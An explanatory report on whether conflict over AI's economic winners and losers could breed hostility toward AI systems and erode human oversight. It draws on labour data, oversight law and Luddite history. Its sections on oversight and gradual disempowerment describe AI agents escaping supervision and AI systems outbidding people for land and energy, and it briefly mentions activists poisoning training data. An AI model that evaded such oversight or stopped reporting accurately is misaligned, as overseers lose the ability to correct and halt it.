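# Conflict over the gains and losses from AI, and hostility between humans and AI systems

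## What is the claim about AI, inequality and hostility?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or reading a medical scan. Its spread raises the income and power of some people and firms and threatens those of others. A dispute over who receives the gains from such a change and who bears the losses is called a distributional conflict. Earlier machines also set off such conflicts. The best known involved the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Many people already expect to lose from AI. "Disruption has winners and losers," the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), adding that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners".

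The claim is that conflict over the gains and losses from AI will turn people against AI systems themselves, and that this hostility will damage the supervision that keeps AI safe. If so, unequal gains are a safety problem as well as a question of fairness, and even a government that cares only about safety has a reason to compensate people who lose out. But efforts to calm the public could weaken a useful demand for regulation if the claim is wrong.

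### The five links

The claim is a chain, and different evidence could break it at each point.

1. AI creates concentrated winners and losers. A concentrated loss falls heavily on a small, identifiable group, such as the illustrators in one city, while the gains go to others or spread so thinly that few people notice them. Pay and employment records would break this link if workers in the occupations that AI can do best kept pace with everyone else, or if displaced workers (people who lose a job, or most of its pay, to a machine or AI system) soon found similar work.

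2. People who lose, or who expect to lose, become angry. Expectation matters because most of the people who worry still have their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He also said: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." That sounds more like resignation than anger, and if most people in his position feel the same way, the chain stops here.

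3. The anger settles on AI rather than on other causes. A firm that cuts jobs may be responding to AI, to weak sales or to its own bad decisions, and the people it dismisses often cannot tell which. Their judgement about who or what caused the loss is blame attribution. Studies in which displaced workers mostly name their employer, the government or foreign competition would count against this link.

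4. The anger becomes action against AI systems. Backlash means organised demands or actions against a technology or its owners, which is already more than worry recorded in polls. Hostility toward AI systems is narrower still: it means treating the systems themselves as opponents. The link fails if protesters go after companies and building sites and leave the systems alone, or if people complain to pollsters and carry on using AI.

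5. The action weakens oversight. Some visible loss has to follow, such as fewer people willing to test systems or report faults. If the places with the most hostility ended up with more inspectors and stricter tests, the claim would be wrong at its most important point.

The worry is the easiest part of this claim to document. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Concern is much milder than anger, though, and these respondents may have been thinking of many things besides income.

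A chain like this is less likely to hold than any single link. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7^5, or about 17%. The number of people needed also varies by link. A few hundred determined people could sabotage a system or drive inspectors out of their jobs, whereas a shift in national policy takes millions of voters. The chain could therefore matter even if it holds only for a small minority.

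### Four targets of anger

News reports about "anti-AI" feeling tend to combine grievances about different things. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists fears about jobs, electricity prices, the enrichment of the wealthy and the environment. Only some of these fears have much to do with what an AI system does.

Some of the anger is directed at AI firms and their executives, and it concerns ownership. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, had this anger in mind when he urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes his warning that otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

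Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, is more local. People may object to a nearby data centre because of their power bills and still use a chatbot every day, so pollsters have reason to ask about AI and data centres separately. The survey behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) did so, but majorities gave the negative answer to both questions.

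Officials who approve data centres, or decline to regulate AI, are a third group. In the poll that Fortune reported, 67% of US adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Violence has been directed at the same groups as public disapproval. *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) describes attacks in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the home of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre.

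Hostility toward the AI systems themselves might mean refusing to work alongside them, feeding them false information or wrecking the equipment they control. But people can attack an AI system while blaming someone else. Some activists, for example, try to corrupt the data from which AI systems learn in order to stop the companies. One way to tell whom a person blames is to ask whether sharing out the gains would reduce their anger. It should if their quarrel is with the owners, but it would not if they regard the AI system as the enemy.

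### AI agents and the people who oversee them

AI agents are the AI systems most likely to take over whole jobs. An agent works towards a goal it has been given, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying such systems, defines an agent as a program in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) keeps track of its progress, plans several steps, and uses other software to carry them out, all without a person approving each step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) emphasizes a loop in which the agent observes, chooses an action, acts, and adjusts to the result. An agent told to arrange a business trip might compare flights, find that the cheapest one has sold out, pick another and pay for it.

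This independence makes agents useful but harder to supervise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international assessment of AI risks, said that agents can work on a problem for hours or days and that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight" (*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

Oversight begins with testing, in which developers and outside evaluators measure what a system can do and "red teams" search for inputs that make it misbehave. Once the system is in use, people monitor it for faults and correct any they find by overruling a result or retraining the system. If necessary, they shut it down. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" to cover both adjusting a system and halting it.

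In practice, several people share this work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's errors for an individual patient. A system designer watches for a decline in accuracy across many patients and retrains the tool. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, can order that retraining. The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, "natural persons" must be able to monitor a high-risk system, disregard its output and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the systems in one annex of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those in another, according to the *AI Act Documents* edition of Article 14.

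A stop button works only if someone is willing to press it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) says an overseer must have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions". Someone who meets the other three conditions but won't make the effort still fails as an overseer. Gaube and colleagues likewise count willingness, meaning a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility, as part of the capacity to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, which gives employers some influence, but concedes that designers may be unable to keep out people with conflicting interests.

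Cooperative oversight here means supervision of AI that depends on willing help from workers, firms, the public and the AI systems themselves. Workers help by reporting faults or exposing their employer's wrongdoing, firms by disclosing incidents, and the public by reporting harm and accepting the cost of inspection. An AI system helps by accurately reporting what it has done and stopping when told to. Calling an AI system "willing" describes its behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

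None of these works measures whether public anger makes overseers less willing, and the effect could be the opposite. People tend to scrutinize the output of automated systems too little, a tendency known as automation bias. An overseer who dislikes the system might check its output more carefully.

### Gradual disempowerment, and what it leaves out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control slowly, without any AI system seizing power, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI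 does the work, that reason weakens, much as it does in states that rely on oil revenue.

The losses then spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues treat protest mostly as a remedy that stops working, because unions lose leverage once AI can replace strikers, and a state with advanced surveillance may predict unrest and shut it down early.

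In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to this picture of a society that slides towards disaster without a serious fight. He examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that feedback in both scenarios only makes the danger worse, and that neither takes proper account of people who notice what is happening to them and organise against it.

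His alternative starts with how people interpret a situation. They act on what they believe about it, and even a false belief can have real effects, as when rumours of a bank's failure cause the run that ruins it. For job cuts, this means the true cause matters less than whom or what the public holds responsible. This bears on the third link in the chain, since the public could blame AI for losses it did not cause or fail to blame it for losses it did cause.

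Beliefs gain political force when organisers give people a shared identity and a common goal, and when their opponents mobilise in response. Jedlička imagines two blocs. The "AI-loyalists" would include entrepreneurs and the employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers, who all depend on the industry's growth. The "anti-AI radicals" would come from groups that know AI mainly through lost jobs, exclusion or lost autonomy. This second bloc would form if those groups did not receive redistribution or protected roles in time. Each bloc would then define itself against the other.

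However, people who lose from AI do not unite so easily. Park and Tegmark (2023) had already modeled this problem in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* using game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on others' choices. In their model, artists and writers who lose income now need support from people who will be harmed later. Those people don't help if they give little weight to their own future or think resistance is futile.

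Two further mechanisms, attachment and reactance, come from psychology. Attachment is the lasting bond that people form with someone who responds to their needs. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. Adults with similar bonds might defend AI in politics. Reactance is the drive to win back a valued freedom that seems threatened. It may lead people to resist an AI system that watches or instructs them, so the same product could add people to both the pro-AI and anti-AI blocs.

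Jedlička's term "social singularity" refers to a break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. He and Kulveit and colleagues disagree on this point. If resistance loses its force once firms and states no longer need people, it matters a great deal whether resistance comes early, and Jedlička gives reasons to think it might.

His paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. He describes his historical analogies as heuristic, meaning that they suggest what to look for but do not predict it, and he calls his review of the precedents "cursory". He does not specify under what conditions one mechanism would outweigh another, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. The paper makes conflict over AI more plausible, but it does little to support the idea that AI systems will be the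 target, because the enemies in his scenario are other people. He also observes that societies have often reacted to the circumstances that inventions helped to create, and not necessarily to the inventions themselves.

### The rival view

On the main rival view, AI will produce losers and many of them will be angry, but their anger will stay directed at owners and governments and will strengthen oversight. Sun describes an "AI populism" whose followers see AI as a project of the elite and hardly care whether it is useful. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* similarly treats AI as a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make the big decisions. People who think this way have good reason to want the technology under public control, and Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* recalls the writer Tom Wheeler's forecast that concentrated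 technology wealth would lead to demands for such control. The October 2026 poll in Fortune fits his forecast: about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Politicians, too, argue mainly about what governments should do. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, finds that the conflict is between those who would speed up AI's adoption and those who would put conditions on it. It also finds that most party families favor adoption, so a public demand for control may not become law. The rival view has better survey evidence behind it than the five-link chain does, but polls record what people want from their government. Oversight also depends on what particular workers and firms are prepared to do, and a country could pass strict rules while the people who have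 to carry them out withdrew their help.

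## Who gains and who loses from AI?

AI can do much of the work in a job without anyone losing that job. Whether AI creates concentrated winners and losers, the first link in the chain, therefore depends on what happens to the savings and on what other work the affected workers can do.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often study automation with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It treats a job as a set of tasks. A clerk at an insurance company might enter claims, check them against the policy and talk to upset customers. The company automates the tasks that software can do more cheaply, and the clerk keeps the rest.

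This pushes wages in both directions. Displacement lowers them, because software now does work the company used to pay people to do. Higher productivity can raise them, because cheaper claims handling lets the company cut its prices and sell more policies, and it then needs more people for the tasks that software can't do. New tasks, such as checking the software's decisions, also increase demand for workers.

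Some arithmetic shows when total wages rise:

total wages = workers' share of income × total income

In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of every 100 tasks and AI takes over 6 of those. The workers' share drops from 60% to 54%, and total income has to grow by more than 11% (60/54 = 1.11) for total wages to rise. If three new tasks for people then replace three that machines used to do, the workers' share recovers to 57% and total income has to grow by only about 5%.

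The rest of the income goes to the owners of capital, which means software, computers, buildings and the firms themselves. If the workers' share falls from 60% to 54% while total income grows by 15%, total wages still rise by 3.5%, but the income of capital owners rises by 32%.

The effect on pay and employment also depends on which tasks the software takes over. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) cites work on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so pay may rise while employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay may fall while employment rises.

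A field study of a call centre shows how hard it is to predict whether workers will gain or lose from AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15% overall. Novices and less-skilled agents resolved 30% more problems per hour, while the most skilled did not improve. This makes beginners more valuable to the employer, but if the number of customers with problems stays the same, the employer needs only 77 beginners to do the work that used to take 100.

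### A worked example with 100 clerks

Suppose an office pays 100 clerks $50,000 a year each. It buys an AI service for $1 million a year and dismisses 80 of the clerks. Its wage bill drops by $4 million, so it gains $3 million a year after paying for the service. The 80 clerks find other work at $35,000, so each loses $15,000 a year, and together they lose $1.2 million.

The office could pay the clerks the full $1.2 million and still keep $1.8 million. Economists say that such a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full. The test does not require them to do so. Actual compensation needs a contract, a law or a tax that moves the money. Without one, each clerk is $15,000 a year poorer, though severance pay might cover a few months of that loss.

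The gain does not always cover the loss, either. If the clerks spend a whole year looking for work, they lose $4 million in total, which is more than the office saves. Their losses equal the office's savings if the search lasts just under eight months. If the AI service cost $3.9 million a year, the office would still buy it to save $100,000, but the clerks would still lose $1.2 million. The losses would then exceed the gains unless the AI company made a large profit on the deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology that replaces workers while barely raising productivity "so-so" automation.

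Competition may also shift much of the $3 million gain to customers. If rival offices buy the same service, they may all have to lower their prices, and hundreds of thousands of customers could each save a few dollars. The loss would stay concentrated, because each clerk would still lose $15,000.

### Employment in late 2026

Few people in the United States, where researchers have studied the question most closely, have so far gone through what the clerks did. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though that rate makes the economy look somewhat better than it was, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell only because some 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly wages had grown by 3% in a year, while prices had risen by 3.7%.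 None of this is evidence of an effect from AI in particular. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

A better test compares workers whose occupations differ in "exposure", an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. SIEPR reports that between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the first figure should be clearly higher. But unemployment figures would not include the 80 clerks once they had found jobs at $35,000.

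Surveys of employers also suggest a small effect on employment. Only 5% of firms told the US Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that the workers' tasks had changed but their employment, hours and earnings had not. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over two years, though this may be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

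### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of loss concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, revised August 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers, with data up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

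The 19% shortfall measures how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of jobs that disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. Roughly half of the shortfall therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

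Two details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The declines appear mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist their own work. The study also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. AI systems that learn from text should be better at using textbook knowledge.

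Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI services, dispute this explanation. They analysed 238 million online job postings and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. About 38% of the most exposed workers are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% of the least exposed. These industries depend heavily on borrowing costs.

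Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. Suppose a profession has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or loses a job for a year. Everyone gets a year older, which leaves no 22-year-olds. The group aged 22 to 25 therefore shrinks by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size because younger workers have aged into it. In line with this, they found that postings for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel.

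Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August revision, the gap persisted when they controlled for exposure to interest rates and left out technology firms. It also kept widening long after rates peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet's postings data end in August 2025, so those data can't account for the later widening. The critics have the better case on the early period. With the controls that Brynjolfsson and colleagues added to an earlier version, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR, and by then both the technology and its use had advanced a good deal.

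Another reason for caution about blaming AI is that similar declines in young workers' relative employment occurred around two earlier recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to measure how employment in exposed industries changed relative to other industries, then subtracted the result for older workers from the result for young workers. The difference was about -16% by the end of 2025. It was about -15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about -18% for the 2008–2009 recession and its aftermath, before this kind of AI existed. However, no comparable recession preceded the recent decline, and the figure was unusually low compared with other periods without a downturn. In a separate household survey, the difference was about -12%, but it shrank to about -2% when they gave every occupation in every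 state equal weight. Meng and Chen conclude that their data can neither attribute the decline to AI nor rule AI out.

Studies of individual firms should better identify the cause, but their findings also conflict. In research reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that US firms that adopted AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mostly by hiring fewer juniors. The Danish researchers found that adoption had no such effect on early careers.

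Recent graduates don't show up in large numbers among the unemployed either. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, which SIEPR puts at 1.6 points higher than three years before. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment that summer relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even when counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed.

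Together, these studies make it likely that young people have found it harder to enter exposed occupations. They also make it plausible that AI explains part of the difficulty since 2024, but they do not show how much.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoffs are more visible than missing vacancies. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But the cuts they attributed to AI rose by 160% to 142,393, or 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same count.

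In November, employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts, more than 16 times October's number. The jump probably came from a few large announcements. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI. Some of these plans stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

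These numbers rely on the reasons employers give for job cuts, and employers may mention AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales or careless hiring during the pandemic. SIEPR also notes that some firms seem to cut staff to free up cash for AI investments. Those workers lose their jobs because of AI even though no AI system does their work. The total is still modest compared with overall unemployment. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces official statistics, puts the number of unemployed Americans at 6.9 million, about 48 times the number of cuts that employers had attributed to AI that year.

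*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) raises the possibility that, for now, AI is leading employers to leave more jobs unfilled than they cut. A dismissed clerk knows what happened and has 79 colleagues in the same position, but an applicant who gets no reply to 200 applications may never learn whether the reason was software, interest rates or a better candidate.

### Who receives the gains

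Payroll records make the losses easier to trace than the gains. In the clerk example, the office's owners receive $3 million at first. The AI company receives $1 million and pays part of it to chip makers, electricity suppliers and the builders of data centres. Some workers gain this way. According to Rainey, US manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, helped by investment in AI.

The AI company's share of the gain depends on its rivals. If no other system could do the work, the company could charge the office nearly $4 million, because that is what the 80 clerks cost, and take almost the whole saving. If several companies offer similar systems, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and the gain passes to offices and then to their customers. The concentration of AI wealth therefore depends partly on how many firms can afford to compete. *AI's Economy and Its Political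 and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has already increased the concentration of capital. It adds that this gives technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

The gains may also go abroad. Suppose the office is in Ireland and the AI company is in the United States. Irish clerks lose $1.2 million in wages, the Irish government loses the tax on those wages, and the $1 million fee leaves the country. Ireland still gains overall if the office's owners are Irish, since they gain $3 million. If they are American too, Ireland's direct gain is whatever tax it can collect on the extra profit. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so many other countries could be in Ireland's position.

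### Costs other than lost jobs

AI can leave people worse off even if they have no connection to the work it replaces. Electricity is the most widely discussed example. A data centre may need new power lines and generating plants, and utilities normally charge their customers for these. Suppose the additional equipment costs $120 million a year and the data centre's contract covers $90 million of it. If the utility spreads the remaining $30 million over a million households, each pays $30 more a year. If the data centre instead pays more than its additional cost, the surplus helps pay for the existing grid and other customers' bills can fall. Rising fuel prices and repairs to old lines also raise bills, so higher bills near a data centre don't prove that it caused them.

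This cost is tiny for each household compared with the clerk's $15,000. But everyone in the area pays it, and people can point to a building they believe is responsible. This may partly explain the protests over data centres, discussed later.

Meng and Chen point out that entry-level jobs provide training and a route to promotion as well as pay, so young people who miss a first job lose all three. If employers keep their experienced staff but recruit fewer beginners, current workers stay secure and the losses fall on people who have not yet joined the workforce. The full harm to that group would appear only years later, in careers that started late or in another field.

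### Losses that people expect

Many more people expect to lose from AI than have lost so far. Expert forecasts give some idea of how reasonable that expectation is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents made predictions for 2030 and 2050, first based on their own view of AI progress and then assuming rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

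Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. Their main forecasts stayed close to existing trends, with the US economy growing by about 2.5% a year. They expected AI to improve a great deal, but thought firms would take years to reorganise around it and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow them further. The survey closed before much of the AI progress of 2026, so the economists might give the rapid scenario a higher probability today.

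If progress is rapid, the economists expect serious losses. The median economist predicted that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would drop from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They were far from certain, giving an 80% chance that the 2050 rate would be between 45.5% and 61%. Participation had already fallen to 61.8% by November 2026, but retirements also lower it, so this is weak evidence that the rapid scenario has begun.

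The survey's starkest forecast about wealth was for the same scenario. The median respondent expected the richest 10% of Americans to own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a level last seen in 1939. The other 90% would see their share fall from 25% to 20% over those two decades. They would still own more in dollars if total wealth grew by over a quarter, which is likely if the economy grows by 3.5% a year, as the economists predicted for this scenario. Most people could therefore become richer while falling further behind the top 10%, and economic forecasts can't show whether they would regard that as a loss.

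Members of the public gave a 59% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, close to the 61% that economists gave. Specialists disagree more about timing and who will bear the losses. According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs expects US employers to keep hiring and dismissing few people for another year, and sees the wave of layoffs as delayed. Berger, a labour economist, doubts in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) that mass unemployment will come at all. He expects a long series of changes, each of which may be sudden for the occupation concerned and bring lower pay or a costly move to other work. National unemployment could then stay low for decades while one occupation after another went through what happened to the 80 clerks.

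## Why did English workers break machines, and how did the state respond?

Workers who lose income to a machine can look for other work or fight. English textile workers and farm labourers fought so often between 1811 and 1832 that historians know a good deal about who took part, what they attacked and what they wanted. These conflicts provide some of the best evidence on whether concentrated losses lead to violence, and on whether the workers treat the machine or its owner as the enemy.

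### The Luddite campaigns

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to a story of the time, took a hammer to his knitting frame when his master criticised his work. Workers in three regions used the name, but *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) describes their conflicts as rather different. All three broke out during a slump. War with France and a trade dispute with the United States had closed export markets, unemployment was rising, and two poor harvests had pushed up food prices.

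The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where framework knitters made stockings on hand-operated frames. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece, and most knitters rented their frames by the week. By 1811 piece rates were falling, and some hosiers were using "wide" frames to make cheaper stockings. A wide frame produced a flat sheet of cloth, which workers then cut up and sewed into shape. Women and apprentices could operate a wide frame with little training. The knitters regarded these "cut-ups" as shoddy goods that would ruin the trade, and they believed that a charter from Charles II allowed the destruction of frames that made them. Knitters had long used wide frames without complaint to make other goods, such as pantaloons.

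Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold began cautiously, by disabling frames that made cut-ups instead of breaking them. They removed small parts called jack-wires and left them in local churches as hostages for fair treatment, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. When the hosiers refused to give way, a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames in one night in March. The hosiers then recommended a return to the old prices, and the county was fairly quiet until that agreement broke down in the autumn.

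On 10 November, defenders shot dead one of a group attacking a hosier's house in Bulwell. The others forced their way in and smashed his wide frames and his furniture, but left his standard frames alone. A ballad praised Ludd because "his wrath is entirely confined to wide frames" and to employers who cut the old prices. However, the knitters later broke some standard frames whose owners paid low rates or employed women.

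In Yorkshire, by contrast, the machine itself threatened to abolish a trade. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears, and a shearing frame could do this work instead. From February 1812, armed men with blackened faces broke shearing frames in small workshops around Huddersfield. At Honley they smashed a newly bought frame that its nervous owner had already taken apart, but left all his hand shears undamaged. Within about six weeks, most small owners had lost their frames or taken them down.

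That left the large mills, whose owners were better prepared. William Cartwright and a party of soldiers drove off an assault on his mill at Rawfolds on 12 April, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month, Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire attacked factories that used steam-powered looms. Their campaign overlapped with food riots and radical politics, and crowds of up to 3,000 people took part in daylight. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms. Some threats were still quite precise. A letter to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, gave him seven days to remove certain machines, and the writer explained that burning the factory at once would have hurt other employers who shared the building.

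### Machine-breaking as wage bargaining

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much of this machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase that has shaped the debate since. He argued that an ordinary strike was weak because the knitters lived in scattered villages and had no strike funds, so an employer could often find someone else to do the work. But nobody could work on a broken frame, and breaking it also destroyed some of the owner's capital, whereas a strike cost him only a few weeks' profit.

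In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham, who was unsympathetic to the knitters, similarly observed that knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm just by refusing its work. He thought destroying the frames had probably been the most effective method against firms that rented them out.

Hobsbawm showed that this tactic was much older than the factories. Weavers and miners had used it throughout the eighteenth century, choosing whatever targets would hurt the employer most. In 1802 the cloth finishers of Wiltshire attacked mills, but they also burned hayricks and kennels and cut down trees, which suggests that their grievance was not against machinery.

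He accepted that other attacks expressed opposition to labour-saving machines, but thought the workers were defending their jobs, pay and independence. In 1778–80, Lancashire rioters destroyed large spinning machines suitable only for factories but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer. Coal miners, who were known for rioting, accepted new techniques that did not affect the position of the men who cut the coal.

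Hobsbawm overstates his case when he says the East Midlands attacks were not directed against new machinery at all. Randall agrees that pay and custom mattered most there, but his account shows that workers also objected to a new use of the wide frame. Yorkshire fits the bargaining model poorly, because the croppers wanted the shearing frames gone and by 1812 had little hope of a deal with the mill owners.

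Historians also disagree about how well organised the machine-breakers were. Hobsbawm thought that rioting suited trades where unions hardly existed, and Malcolm Thomis saw machine-breaking as a sign of weak unions. Randall objects that the croppers had one of the most powerful craft unions outside London, and that the knitters collected over 10,000 signatures for a petition within days. Matthew Roberts found that unions and appeals to the law mattered in Nottingham itself but much less in the surrounding villages, a correction that Griffin accepts.

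Historians also disagree about the machine breakers' politics. E. P. Thompson saw a movement close to revolution, while Thomis saw a deliberate policy of breaking machines and little else. John Dinwiddy's position between the two fits the regional evidence best. He found that trade disputes and revolutionary politics became entangled in the north as the campaign went on, but saw no sign of this in the East Midlands.

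### Laws, troops and executions

Frame-breaking was already a serious crime. An Act of 1788 punished it with transportation to a penal colony for 7 to 14 years, but Randall notes that no one had ever used the Act successfully. Witnesses were hard to find. Nottingham's authorities set aside £2,000 for rewards but had to admit failure. Many neighbours sympathised with the Luddites, and others had reason to keep quiet. *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, from the National Archives, reproduces a notice of December 1811 that threatened informers with death.

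Parliament raised the penalty with *The Frame Breaking Act*, dated 20 March 1812, which made frame-breaking punishable by death for the next two years. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports an objection in the House of Commons that the law might take lives without preventing any offences. The town clerk of Nottingham objected that his informants had told him they would stop helping if their evidence could get someone hanged. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under the Act. When the Nottinghamshire court tried frame-breakers that March, it applied the 1788 law because their offences predated the Act, and it transported five men.

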